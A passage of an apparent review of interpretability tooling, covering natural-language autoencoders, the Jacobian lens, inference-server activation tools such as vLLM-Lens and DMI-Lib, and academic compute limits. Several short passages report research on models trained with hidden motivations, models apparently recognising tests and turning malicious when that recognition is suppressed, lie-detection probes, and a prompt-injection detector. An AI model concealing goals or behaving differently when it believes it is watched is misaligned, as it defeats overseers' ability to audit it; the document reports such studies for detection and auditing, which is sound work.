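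Outsiders cannot repeat these measurements because they have neither the weights nor the conversations. The reviewer, who otherwise praises Anthropic's work, is not fully convinced that NLAs are a good way to detect whether a model recognises a test. Results from the Jacobian lens agreed with those from the NLAs, which helps somewhat, but both methods rely on the same connection between activations and words, so they could share errors.

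Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that its researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation, so they knew the correct answer. The motivation caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An auditor without access to the training data identified the motivation in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA, and in less than 3 percent with other tools.

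Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in similar tests. When they removed activations connected with words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had previously behaved well. The reviewer suggests that part of this effect may occur simply because the change makes the model less likely to write those words, which would alter everything it writes afterwards.

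Some uses involve training. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped researchers find the training data responsible. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to explain the ethical principles relevant to a situation if someone interrupted it and asked. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the corresponding activations mostly reversed the improvement. A university group can try this training method on an open-weight model, but it usually cannot search the original training data for the cause of a strange behaviour, because most developers of open-weight models do not publish that data.

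#### Reasons and replies

Anthropic explains its releases more fully than its decisions to keep things private. When it released Circuit Tracer, it said understanding of AI lagged far behind its abilities and that it wanted to make research easier for the wider community. It released the NLAs so that others could develop the method and gain experience with it. It did not explain in either announcement why it keeps the versions for Claude inside the company.

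One likely reason Anthropic has not released NLAs for Claude is that the verbaliser and the reconstructor are modified copies of the model they explain, so publishing them would mean publishing most of Claude's weights. A Jacobian lens reveals much less but, like a transcoder, is useless without activations to apply it to. Asking Anthropic to release these components therefore mostly means asking for access to Claude, either through its weights or through a service that returns activations or explanations.

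Some critics dismiss the releases because Anthropic publishes tools for other companies' models while keeping its own models closed. Others reply that working code and trained NLAs for Llama are useful to anyone who studies Llama, whatever Anthropic does with Claude. Both are right, since the releases give researchers more tools but no more access to Claude.

Competing laboratories can use what Anthropic publishes more easily than universities can. The reviewer wanted to replicate the Jacobian lens for audits of Google's Gemini, and judged the calculation feasible even for frontier models. A laboratory can apply a published method to its own closed model within weeks. Academics who want to check the results on Anthropic's model or Gemini still depend on the company that owns it.

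## 2026: public tools for models of a trillion parameters

In April 2026, Desai and colleagues wrote that interpretability methods were still largely incompatible with realistic multi-GPU use of models above 10 billion parameters. The largest open-weight models were by then about a hundred times that size, and some behaviour seemed to appear only in large models. The developers of vLLM-Lens, released the same month, cite research by Read and others that found signs that Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, recognised when it was being tested, but did not find this in smaller models.

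Running trillion-parameter models at a useful speed requires an inference server, and vLLM and SGLang are two of the leading open-source ones. Most earlier interpretability tools relied on Hugging Face's Transformers, which vLLM-Lens's developers estimate is about ten times slower than vLLM. The public tools of 2026 therefore try to get activations directly from the inference servers.

### Prefill and decode

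An inference server first processes the prompt, many tokens at a time (prefill), then generates the answer with a separate forward pass for each token (decode). A prompt of 1,000 tokens may need only one pass, while an answer of 200 tokens needs about 200. Prefill is limited mainly by how fast the GPUs can calculate. During decode, the GPUs spend most of their time reading from memory, because every pass has to read the weights again but does little calculation with them.

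Many experiments need only prefill. The activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the server can process existing text as a prompt. This includes text the model generated, which the researcher can send back together with the question. Steering has to work during decode because it is meant to change each token before the model generates the next one.

### Why ordinary hooks fail

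Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes four optimisations that interfere with hooks. One is that servers merge requests from many users into a single batch. In Hugging Face's code, the activations usually form a three-dimensional array of prompts, tokens and vector entries. A server instead puts the tokens of all the prompts one after another. If three users send prompts of five, one and three tokens, a hook receives nine rows with no indication of which user each row belongs to. Setting `activation[:, 4]` to zero would normally erase the fifth token's vector in each prompt. On the server, it would erase the fifth number in all nine vectors, which could change all three answers without causing an error.

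Servers also cut long prompts into chunks to limit memory use and keep scheduling smooth. With chunks of 4,096 tokens, a 10,000-token document takes three forward passes, and the hook runs in each. Counting from zero, row 100 of the second chunk is token 4,196 of the document.

Tensor parallelism causes a different kind of mistake, in which a hook records only part of a result. In Llama's MLPs, as vLLM's *Distributed Inference with vLLM* explains, each GPU calculates some of the neurons and their contribution to the layer's output. The GPUs then add up these contributions in a step called an all-reduce. A hook on the neurons records only one GPU's share, which is easy to notice because the vector is too short. A hook just before the all-reduce records a vector with the right length but the wrong values. If two GPUs contribute (1, 2) and (3, −1), the true output is (4, 1), and neither GPU's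 hook records it. After the all-reduce, every GPU has the full result, so a simple hook on eight GPUs would save eight copies.

The fourth obstacle is CUDA graphs, which are recordings of the GPU operations in a forward pass. Replaying a recording saves the time of launching each operation separately, which helps most in decode, where the passes are short. But an ordinary hook is a Python function, and the server doesn't run the model's Python code during a replay. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that such hooks force the server to run the model in a slower way.

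### Goodfire's pipeline for Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire wanted to train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot stores most of the weights in 4 bits, so they take up about 600 GB and fit on one server with eight GPUs. Goodfire forked SGLang rather than vLLM because it expected SGLang's code to need fewer changes.

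The engineers avoided two of the obstacles. They captured the residual stream right after a layer adds its MLP output, when the GPUs have already combined their partial results, so the software did not have to gather data from each GPU. They also left out support for CUDA graphs, because the texts already existed and the job needed only prefill. These choices kept the fork small, but as described it gives no access to individual MLP neurons or attention heads.

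The next problem was getting the activations off the GPUs. In the FlexModel test of 2023, copying them to main memory had caused most of the delay. Goodfire keeps that transfer out of the forward pass:

1. The GPU copies the activations into a staging area in its own memory, which the software has reserved in advance. The software also puts a short record in a ring buffer (a queue of fixed size that reuses its oldest slots), noting where the copy is and which tokens it belongs to.
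2. A separate thread on the CPU waits for a signal that the copy is complete. It then moves the activations to "pinned" main memory, which the operating system keeps in place so that the GPU can transfer data to it directly.
3. Another thread sorts the activations, compresses them and writes them to disk.

The model waits only for the copy within the GPU, which is fast. The other two steps run while it processes the next batch.

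The third step also has to undo the server's merging and cutting. The writer splits each batch into its original sequences and labels every piece with a sequence ID, a token position and a chunk number. A token's position in the document is its position within the chunk plus the chunk's starting point. Some of SGLang's internal fields, such as `seq_lens`, mean different things in prefill and decode, so the code also has to check which phase it is in.

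A mistake in these labels could be hard to detect, because SAE training uses only the vectors and would work just as well with the wrong labels. But the feature dashboards would show the wrong words, and a researcher might conclude that the features were meaningless.

#### Checking the numbers

Goodfire collected activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens, at 14,000 tokens per second on each server. At that rate, ten servers take just under six hours, as the company says, and one server would take about two and a half days.

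Goodfire's reported storage figure, about 33 TB after compression, is also plausible. Kimi K2's residual stream has 7,168 values per token, so 3 billion tokens at 2 bytes per value take up 43 TB before compression. The compressed data is a third the size of what Anthropic had to shuffle in 2023.

The company's comparison with slower methods is less careful. It writes that collecting the activations at 100 tokens per second would take more than a year, but it would take 347 days. It also estimates that a simpler method on the same hardware would take closer to a week, which works out to about 500 tokens per second on each of ten servers. That is a more realistic baseline, and the fork would be nearly 30 times as fast as that.

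Six hours on 80 GPUs is about 480 GPU hours, which a well-funded university group could probably afford. Goodfire describes its fork in detail but does not link to the code, and it is unclear whether the company has published it elsewhere. If it hasn't, the group would first have to write the software.

After training the SAE, Goodfire used its features to steer the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Users could turn features up or down while the model was reasoning. The steering software builds on the same fork, but Goodfire shows only a demonstration and doesn't explain how the software works or report its speed. Steering happens during decode, where CUDA graphs matter more, so the speed of the collection job is weak evidence of how fast steering runs.

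### vLLM-Lens

vLLM-Lens is a plugin, so researchers can install it alongside vLLM and don't need a fork. The package page *vLLM-lens* names Alan Cooney as its developer and credits Sid Black with the idea behind one part of the design. The code is public under an MIT licence, in the GitHub account that the UK's AI Security Institute uses for its software. The plugin works as follows:

1. The researcher adds instructions to an ordinary request, for instance to return the residual stream at layer 21 or to add a steering vector there.
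2. During the forward pass, the plugin looks up where each request begins in the merged batch. For prompts of five, one and three tokens, vLLM stores the boundaries 0, 5, 6 and 9, so the second user's only token is in row 5. The plugin reads or changes only the rows of the request that asked for it.
3. It moves the activations to main memory, compresses them without loss and returns them with the answer.

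With tensor parallelism, every GPU holds the same copy of the residual stream, so the plugin reads it from only one. But the plugin has to add the steering vector on every GPU, because otherwise the copies would no longer match.

Each request carries its own instructions, so one batch can contain a steered conversation, one monitored by a probe and an ordinary one. Users can therefore share a loaded model and also a forward pass, which NDIF did not offer in 2024. They send vectors and layer numbers instead of Python code, which should make sharing less risky than it was with Garçon.

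*vLLM-Lens* (2026) describes a plugin that lets researchers generate a model's answers with vLLM and study its activations in the same run. Previously, they often had to load the model again in Transformers to study the activations. The plugin also connects to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, so an auditor can question a model and check its activations for signs of lying in the same test.

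#### Speed on one GPU and on several machines

The developers advertise vLLM-Lens as 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives. These figures come from a single test in which each tool generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, an older Meta model, and saved the residual stream at one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as NNsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens.

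vLLM-Lens was about 20 percent slower than vLLM running without saving activations. By these figures, vLLM alone is roughly ten times as fast as Transformers, so the speed advantage comes from the vLLM server, and the plugin preserves most of it. The developers note that they ran the test on the cluster they had optimised vLLM-Lens for, which may have favoured it.

In a second test, they applied three lie-detection probes to the model's activations on 371 samples from a role-playing dataset. Each machine had four H100 GPUs. The last column is calculated by multiplying the time by the number of GPUs.

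| Model | Parameters | Machines | GPUs | Time (min:s) | GPU minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 1 | 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 16 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM-5 (8-bit weights) | 745 billion | 5 | 20 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 16 | 4:26 | 71 |

The experiment takes little more than twice as long on Kimi K2.5 as on Gemma, but uses about 18 times as much GPU time. Because a run takes under five minutes, it is practical for a researcher with 16 H100s to try several versions of an experiment on a trillion-parameter model. The test measured only time, not whether the probes detected lies correctly. It also included no competing tool, because NNsight's vLLM version ran out of memory when the developers tried it on several machines.

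vLLM-Lens supports tensor and pipeline parallelism so that it can run on several machines. It also works with expert parallelism, which puts a model's experts on different GPUs, and data parallelism, which runs several copies of the model.

vLLM-Lens's main limitation is that it reads and changes only the residual stream. This is enough for probes, most steering and many SAEs, but not for switching off a single attention head or MLP neuron. Cooney suggests letting a coding agent add any missing hooks. The announcement also mentions plans for a Garçon-style interface.

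### interp-engine

Neuronpedia's public services needed access to more of the model than the residual stream. On 31 August 2026, Lin released interp-engine, the program that now runs the site's steering, feature tests, NLAs, circuit tracing and Jacobian lens. It uses vLLM by default and can read and change activations at 34 standard points, including those in newer models that keep several residual streams side by side. The points have the same names in every architecture, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, so researchers get uniform access like that of TransformerLens at a speed closer to an inference server's.

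Lin compares interp-engine with Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In a demonstration of the Jacobian lens, interp-engine finished a generation about seven times as fast, with the same output. He also claims more than 40 times the throughput. The two figures can both be right, because throughput counts the tokens for all users together, so merging requests raises throughput more than it shortens one user's wait. But his announcement doesn't give the hardware or the number of simultaneous requests, so a research group can't infer much from either figure about its own experiments.

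The evidence on accuracy is easier for outsiders to check. Neuronpedia compared the outputs of more than 50 models with those from Transformers and other interpretability tools, and released the test scripts. Lin says the comparisons uncovered several incorrect outputs in other tools, which his team helped to fix. TransformerLens had similar bugs when it rewrote models, and a server's heavily optimised code can introduce more errors.

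Access to more points can take more GPU memory. The engine's fastest mode uses the most, leaving less for long prompts and simultaneous users. An online calculator takes a model and a list of points and suggests the smallest set-up that should work. In Lin's example, which requests the residual stream and attention activations of Qwen 3.6 27B, the calculator recommends a single GPU and provides the code to load the model. This could save a small group from renting hardware that is too small.

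### Hooks inside the recording

A tool can read activations while using CUDA graphs if it records the copy operation as part of the graph. The GPU then repeats the copy in every replay without any Python running. Yu and colleagues at the University of Maryland built DMI-Lib this way. Like Goodfire's fork, it copies activations to a buffer on the GPU and moves them to main memory in the background, but it works during decode as well as prefill.

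In tests on an H100, using models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and seven points per layer, DMI-Lib had an average overhead of 3.6 percent, compared with 46.9 percent for ordinary PyTorch hooks and 62.3 percent for NNsight with Transformers. Its overhead also stayed at a few percent in tests with four GPUs. All these models are much smaller than Kimi K2.5, so we don't yet know how the method performs at that size.

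Copying in the background helps only as long as the connection between the GPU and main memory can keep up. In a prefill test with all 325 available points, including attention patterns, DMI-Lib's overhead was 575 to 726 percent. With a small set of points, it was 13 to 32 percent. A larger buffer only delays the slowdown. When the buffer fills, the researcher must accept a slower model or missing data, and DMI-Lib lets them choose in advance which requests to drop.

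Yu and colleagues also found that reading an activation can change the model's output slightly. Servers often fuse several operations into one and keep the intermediate result at high precision. To save that result, DMI-Lib has to interrupt the fused operation and may round the value to 2 bytes. On a small Qwen model, the output changed when they read the query and key vectors of attention heads, but hooks on the residual stream and the MLP left it bit-for-bit identical. Comparisons between two runs should therefore use the same hooks in both, even when only one run's data is needed.

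At present, DMI-Lib can only read activations. The project's repository, *DMI*, calls it a research preview and lists steering among its plans.

IBM's plugin vLLM Hook can already steer models. When Yu and colleagues tested an early version at one request per second, users waited 152 to 252 milliseconds for the first token, compared with 12 to 34 milliseconds for vLLM alone. That result is now out of date, because Ko, Fang and colleagues presented a new version in *vLLM Hook v1* in November 2026 that puts both reading and steering into the CUDA graphs by default. They describe the remaining slowdown as small.

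Because fast attention routines don't store attention patterns, vLLM Hook saves the query and key vectors and later uses them to recalculate the patterns of chosen heads. One of its examples uses this to look for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a text it is processing. If certain heads' attention to the original instructions is unusually low, the text may contain an attack.

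vLLM has since gained a function of its own for saving activations. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by DMI-Lib's developers, it saves the residual stream at chosen layers, and only for prompt tokens. For Qwen3-4B this amounts to 37 arrays per request, whereas DMI-Lib makes about 438 captures per forward pass. A researcher who only wants to train an SAE on the residual stream may not need more. IBM's *vLLM Hook* page notes a less obvious cost, which is that the built-in function loads a second, smaller model and so leaves less GPU memory for requests.

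### NNsight on vLLM

NNsight's vLLM version is meant to let researchers write experiments in ordinary Python and run them at the speed of a vLLM server. In the spring of 2026, however, vLLM-Lens's developers found that NNsight 0.6.3 lacked pipeline parallelism, supported only one release of vLLM and was hard to debug.

NNsight's poor speed in the comparison with vLLM-Lens seems to have been mostly a temporary problem. In a further experiment, described as provisional, an unreleased version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. By November NNsight had reached version 0.8.4, and the package page for that version, *nnsight*, still lists a vLLM wrapper, so the tenfold difference in speed is no longer a good reason to avoid NNsight.

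### Choosing between the tools

| Tool | Activations it reaches | Can change them | Several machines | Reported speed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's fork | residual stream, one point per layer | yes, method unpublished | one copy of the model on each | 14,000 tokens per second per server | Goodfire |
| vLLM-Lens | residual stream | yes | yes, up to five tested | 8.1 times Transformers | its developers |
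| interp-engine | 34 standard points | yes | not stated | about 7 times Transformers for one generation | its developer |
| NNsight on vLLM | chosen in Python code | yes | no pipeline parallelism in 0.6.3 | equal to vLLM-Lens on one GPU, 1.9 times slower on four | vLLM-Lens's developers |
| vLLM Hook v1 | residual stream, queries and keys | residual stream | not stated | "small" slowdown | its developers |
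| DMI-Lib | residual stream, attention vectors, MLP, logits | no | four GPUs tested | 0.4 to 6.8 percent overhead | its developers |

The speeds are not comparable, because the developers used different models, hardware and tasks. Almost every figure comes from the tool's own developers, and the only outside measurements of NNsight and vLLM Hook come from developers of a competing tool. There seems to be no neutral test of the current versions on one model. For now, it is better to choose a tool by which parts of a model it can access than by its advertised speed. vLLM-Lens has the best evidence for residual stream work on models too large for one machine, while interp-engine suits experiments that also involve attention or the MLPs.

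Gradients are the most important thing that inference servers don't readily provide. A backward pass needs the intermediate values that the servers discard. NNsight can calculate gradients, but the example on its package page uses Transformers, not vLLM. The developers of the other tools in the table don't claim to support gradients on a server. Lin uses interp-engine for circuit tracing, which normally involves backward passes, but he doesn't say in his announcement whether these run on vLLM.

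Researchers can sometimes compute gradients in one program and run the model in another. A Jacobian lens, for example, needs backward passes only while they calculate it, so they can calculate it once with ordinary PyTorch code and then use it repeatedly on a server. This doesn't work for attribution graphs, which need new gradients for every prompt. For a trillion-parameter model, researchers would have to run those backward passes in slower code that splits the model across many GPUs, much as Garçon did for Anthropic's models in 2021.

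## Does the lack of tools hold academic research back?

The case for public interpretability software usually rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Researchers can answer some important questions only by studying large models.
2. Academic researchers mostly study small ones.
3. Missing software is a main reason for this.
4. Better public tools would therefore lead to more research, or to better research.

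Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues make most of this argument in the paper that introduced NNsight and NDIF, and they produced the count used in the second step. Each step needs its own evidence, because it could be true while the next is false.

### Which questions need a large model

Some behaviour, such as Kimi K2.5's apparent recognition of tests, seems to appear only in very large models, so a group limited to small ones cannot study it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues go further and write that many capabilities appear only in the largest models. But they also cite a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and others, who ask in the title whether such abilities are a mirage.

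Researchers also have good reason to choose small models, because they can sometimes work out the whole mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). Researchers understood only in retrospect that the network used a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves.

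Researchers also use small models to test new methods against known answers. In *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small and tested them on the "greater-than" task, in which the model has to continue a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned. Other researchers had already described the circuit for this task, so Goodfire could check whether the method found it. Goodfire has collected activations from a trillion-parameter model, so it probably didn't choose GPT-2 for lack of software or GPUs.

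It is less clear how far findings from small models carry over to large ones. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) cites a study of Pythia, a family of open models in many sizes, in which several circuits developed similarly during training across model sizes. This supports starting with small models. But the paper also discusses a hypothesis that larger and better-trained models become more alike. If so, one large model may be a better guide to other large models than a small one is.

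Small models aren't always easier to interpret, either. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares three types of circuit in six models and finds that the design of the attention heads mattered more than the number of parameters. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, a circuit usually depended on one or two heads, and switching them off cleanly broke it. In models with the older multi-head design, circuits were more spread out and changed more with the input. Six models are too few to settle the matter, but GPT-2 and Pythia both have the older design, so researchers who pick them for simplicity may be making their work harder.

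The first step therefore holds for work on behaviour that small models lack, but not for much of the work on methods, which would probably stay on small models even if everyone had Anthropic's software.

### The survey of 184 papers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 review of research on the inner workings of transformers. They removed surveys, tutorials and other works without experiments, anything from before 2019, and papers that studied only closed-weight models, custom models or other kinds of network. This left 184 papers. They recorded the largest model studied in each paper and looked up that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25 percent.

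In 60.6 percent of the papers since February 2023, even the largest model scored below 40 percent. Few papers studied models that scored 70 percent or more. In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight release was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

Taking the largest model from each paper was sensible, because a paper that tests GPT-2 alongside a 70-billion-parameter model then counts as work on a large model. Some other choices make the exact percentage less certain. A low MMLU score doesn't always mean a small model, since older models with tens of billions of parameters can score below newer ones with seven billion. Some models, mostly relatives of the early language model BERT, had no score, so the team estimated one from models of similar size. Most of these models are small, so better estimates probably wouldn't change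 the overall finding.

The selection of papers matters more, because all of them come from the reference list of one review, and reviews tend to cite work that has had time to become known. The review first appeared a few months before Llama 3.1 405B, so few if any of the papers could have used that model, which the team treats as the best open-weight one.

The survey also doesn't separate universities from companies. Its rules exclude studies that use only closed or custom models, which removes much of the laboratories' own work. It shows that published research on open-weight models lagged behind the models available, but not that academics study smaller models than laboratory researchers do. That is very likely true, given what Anthropic has published on Claude.

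Above all, the survey doesn't measure why researchers chose their models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that capable open-weight models were available by 2023, so something other than availability must have kept researchers from using them. They suggest that engineering and infrastructure may be part of the reason. The claim is cautious, but they have an interest in it because they offer a remedy for that problem. They published the survey's data and code, so readers can check the count.

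#### Has the picture changed since 2024?

Nobody seems to have repeated the count since the tools of 2026 appeared. A new count would need a different threshold, because Llama 3.1 8B scores well above 40 percent on MMLU. With the old threshold, the result would look much better even if nobody had moved to larger models.

Neuronpedia's model list gives a rough idea of which models public resources now cover. Of the 43 models listed in November 2026, 26 have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and only Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash have more than 32 billion. But large models cost more to host, so the list is a poor guide to which models researchers would like to study.

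Plenty of current papers still study small models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count the characters in a word, covers twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers used TransformerLens and a GPU with 48 GB of memory. The next size up in one of the families, Gemma 2 27B, needs about 54 GB at 2 bytes per value, slightly more than that GPU has. The choice of models is consistent with a memory limit, but the paper doesn't give this as the reason, and one example can't show what is typical.

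### Are GPUs the real shortage?

Academics often name hardware first as what holds them back. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments on large open models as too expensive for most academic groups. At a US National Science Foundation workshop, David Bau, one of NDIF's founders, reported that researchers in his group had about one 48 GB GPU each. For bigger jobs, they shared a handful of university servers with eight A100s each, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024).

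The most detailed figures on academics' computing resources come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing, and only 10 percent had access to H100s, the newest type. 41 percent said their cluster couldn't run one job across several machines. Respondents complained of waiting for GPUs, in one case for up to two or three days.

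Going by these figures, academics can fit larger models on their GPUs than the complaints suggest. The following table shows which models' weights, stored at 2 bytes per value, fit on four GPUs of the types respondents mentioned most often. The prices, from Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), are for the GPUs alone.

| Four GPUs | Memory | Price | 32B model (64 GB) | Llama 3.1 70B (140 GB) | Llama 3.1 405B (810 GB) |
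|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 96 GB | $5,200 | fits | no | no |
| A6000 | 192 GB | $19,200 | fits | fits | no |
| A100 | 320 GB | $76,000 | fits | fits | no |

A researcher with four A6000s or A100s could therefore load a 70-billion-parameter model, as Desai and colleagues did with 192 GB. Activations also need memory, and a model that occupies all four GPUs leaves none for anything else. Still, a shortage of GPUs can't fully explain why so much research used models that scored little better than guessing. Few academics run models of 405 billion parameters or more on their own machines because they lack the GPUs. The vLLM-Lens test of Kimi K2.5 needed 16 H100s, which most people in this survey didn't have and couldn't afford to rent.

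Khandelwal and colleagues' survey is small and may over-represent well-connected researchers, because they recruited people by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels. Access to GPUs is very uneven. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of language-technology researchers in universities and companies, 62 percent of respondents had fewer than eight GPUs, while the 6.6 percent with more than 100 had about 86 percent of the GPUs in the survey. Shared national resources only partly make up for this. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), people at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category in the United States, made up about 71 percent of the users of these resources from 2014 to 2023.

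#### Software can waste a GPU or stretch it

Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how much software improvements help on the same hardware. They estimated that training Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on four A100s would take 41 days with ordinary settings and 18 days with the best combination of efficiency methods. Nine of the 20 combinations of model and GPU type they tested didn't work with ordinary settings, usually because memory ran out. With the right methods and at least two GPUs, all 20 worked.

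A setup that "worked" in this test can still be too slow to use. Training the largest Pythia model in the test on two RTX 3090s would take 7,157 days, or almost 20 years. The test also covered training rather than interpretability, but the forty-fold speed-up by Desai and colleagues shows that better software can save GPU time in interpretability too.

*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European version of NDIF that ran on a server with eight A6000 GPUs. The paper reports that GPUs were the main constraint, but the software also couldn't put two models on one GPU. GPT-2 small took a whole 48 GB GPU although its weights need about 0.5 GB, an 8-billion-parameter model took two, and a 70-billion-parameter model took the other five. At 2 bytes per value, the weights of all three would fill only about two-fifths of the server's memory. Some of the rest was needed as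 working space, but better software could have made room for at least one more small model.

### Closed weights and other explanations

Closed weights can't explain the 60.6 percent figure, because the survey covered only papers that studied at least one open-weight model. The researchers could have downloaded a larger one. Closed weights do prevent some research outside the survey. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude that closed models suit some kinds of research but not mechanistic interpretability.

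Open weights are only sometimes enough, since some questions also require the training data or code. A researcher studying how a circuit formed during training needs saved checkpoints, and may choose Pythia for its checkpoints rather than its size. Open weights also make results easier to check later, because researchers can keep a copy. Closed models become unavailable when companies retire them, as happened to both versions of GPT-3.5 in a well-known comparison from 2023.

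Current methods also limit research. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* calls scale arguably the most significant barrier, partly because detailed circuit analysis depends on expert intuition and a lot of manual work. A faster inference server would shorten runs on a larger model, but researchers would still have more components to examine and explain by hand. Sharkey and colleagues argue that the field needs better techniques as well as wider use of the current ones.

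Missing software therefore seems most likely to be a main obstacle to research on models of roughly 10 to 70 billion parameters. Many academics have hardware that could hold such models, but until recently they often had to write the code themselves. For smaller models, the public tools were already good by 2024. To study much larger models, most groups first need access to someone else's GPUs, and to study closed models they need the company's permission. These boundaries are rough, and nobody has asked a large group of interpretability researchers which shortage determined their choice of model.

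### What the tools have made possible

If the fourth step is right, researchers should achieve more with better tools. The evidence consists of usage figures, researchers' statements and individual examples, with no comparison between people who had a tool and similar people who didn't.

TransformerLens appears to be the most widely used of the libraries. In a comment on Manifund, a site where people raise money for research projects, one supporter counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on it in 2025, including some from Meta's research division and the evaluation group METR. Researchers also use other tools. NDIF lists 32 papers, new SAEs are compared against Gemma Scope, and OpenMOSS extended circuit tracing to attention. This shows that people use the tools, but some of the same researchers might have written their own code without them and published a few months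 later.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) shows more directly how much a shared library can help. In this replication, a different team repeated an earlier study of how GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B handle statements that contradict facts they have learned, and extended it to Llama 3.1 8B. TransformerLens supported all three models, which met a need common to all such studies. But the code specific to the original experiments was spread over several branches, and many scripts needed major changes before they would run.

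The European pilot comes closest to a test of a remote service. In May and June 2025, Heithoff and colleagues gave 16 researchers in seven countries free access to their server for about six weeks. Usage was sparse at first and rose to more than 700 requests in one day near the end. Participants rated ease of use 4.2 out of 5, and many preferred NNsight to TransformerLens, mainly because they could run experiments remotely. The service sometimes crashed when a model was spread over several GPUs, and downloading activations could be slow.

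The late rise in requests might reflect growing skill, an approaching deadline or a few automated experiments. The number of requests also doesn't measure research findings. The organisers had chosen people who already had expertise and needed to run large computations, and such people probably benefit more than the average researcher would.

The pilot also suggests a way to measure the effect. Thirteen of the 29 applicants didn't get access, but comparing their later work with that of the successful applicants would be unfair, because the organisers selected for expertise and for experiments that suited the server. If a future service has more qualified applicants than places, its organisers could draw lots, then record which models each group studies and what each publishes over the next two years. With so few people the result would be imprecise, but it would be better than any of the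 current evidence.

Tools can also change what researchers study without increasing how much they produce. Gemma Scope makes Gemma 2 much easier to study than a model without published SAEs, so some researchers who would have chosen another model will choose Gemma 2. This makes their papers easier to compare, but the field may also learn much more about a few models with good tools than about others.

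### Who keeps the tools working

A public tool needs constant repair because models and other libraries keep changing. For TransformerLens, this work has depended on very few people and little money. In 2025 its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, asked on Manifund for $10,000 for two months of work on what became TransformerBridge, plus $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. Together these came to less than the $19,000 that Khandelwal and colleagues had given as the price of one A100 GPU. Meyer's full goal was $30,000, enough to manage the library for the rest of the year.

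Neel Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and funded the two months himself, disclosing that some of his own projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year. Still, the future of a library used by hundreds of projects had depended partly on one grant-maker who knew it well.

In February 2026 Jonah Larson took over as primary maintainer because Meyer needed to step back. Larson doesn't say why Meyer needed to, so there is no basis for blaming the funding. The change went smoothly, and version 3.0 came out two months later. This was partly luck, because Larson had worked with Meyer in an earlier job, had followed the new version since the summer of 2025 and had been contributing since that autumn. Without someone so well prepared, the half-finished redesign could have stalled.

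NDIF's funding is more secure. It has an award from the US National Science Foundation, and Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, has supported several members of its team. A public award can pay for things that small donations can't, such as engineers and a service that runs all day, but awards end, and public funders may restrict who can use the hardware. The European pilot was even smaller and ran within a master's programme, where the students who know the system best soon graduate.

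Neuronpedia lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, Manifund and Anthropic among its supporters. Five of the nine releases that the site featured in November 2026 came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. This doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic influences the selection, since the company has published many methods and the site also hosts work from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Fudan University. But a site that relies on laboratories for money and methods may find it harder to develop tools that no laboratory wants. Neuronpedia also relies on individuals such as David Chanin, who supplied five of its SAE collections.

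### Coding agents

Coding agents, AI programs that write and test software, greatly reduce the work of writing some of these tools, as the rapid growth in TransformerLens adapters suggests. A group that, like Desai and colleagues, had the weights and GPUs but no suitable program could now ask an agent to write a first version.

Agents do less well where the surrounding software is complicated and poorly documented. vLLM-Lens's developers found that agents struggled to understand vLLM's internals. An experienced engineer had to design the plugin, but agents could then add hooks to it fairly easily. TransformerLens adapters also suit agents, because they all have the same structure and a test can compare their output with Hugging Face's. For a new kind of intervention, there may be no correct output to compare with.

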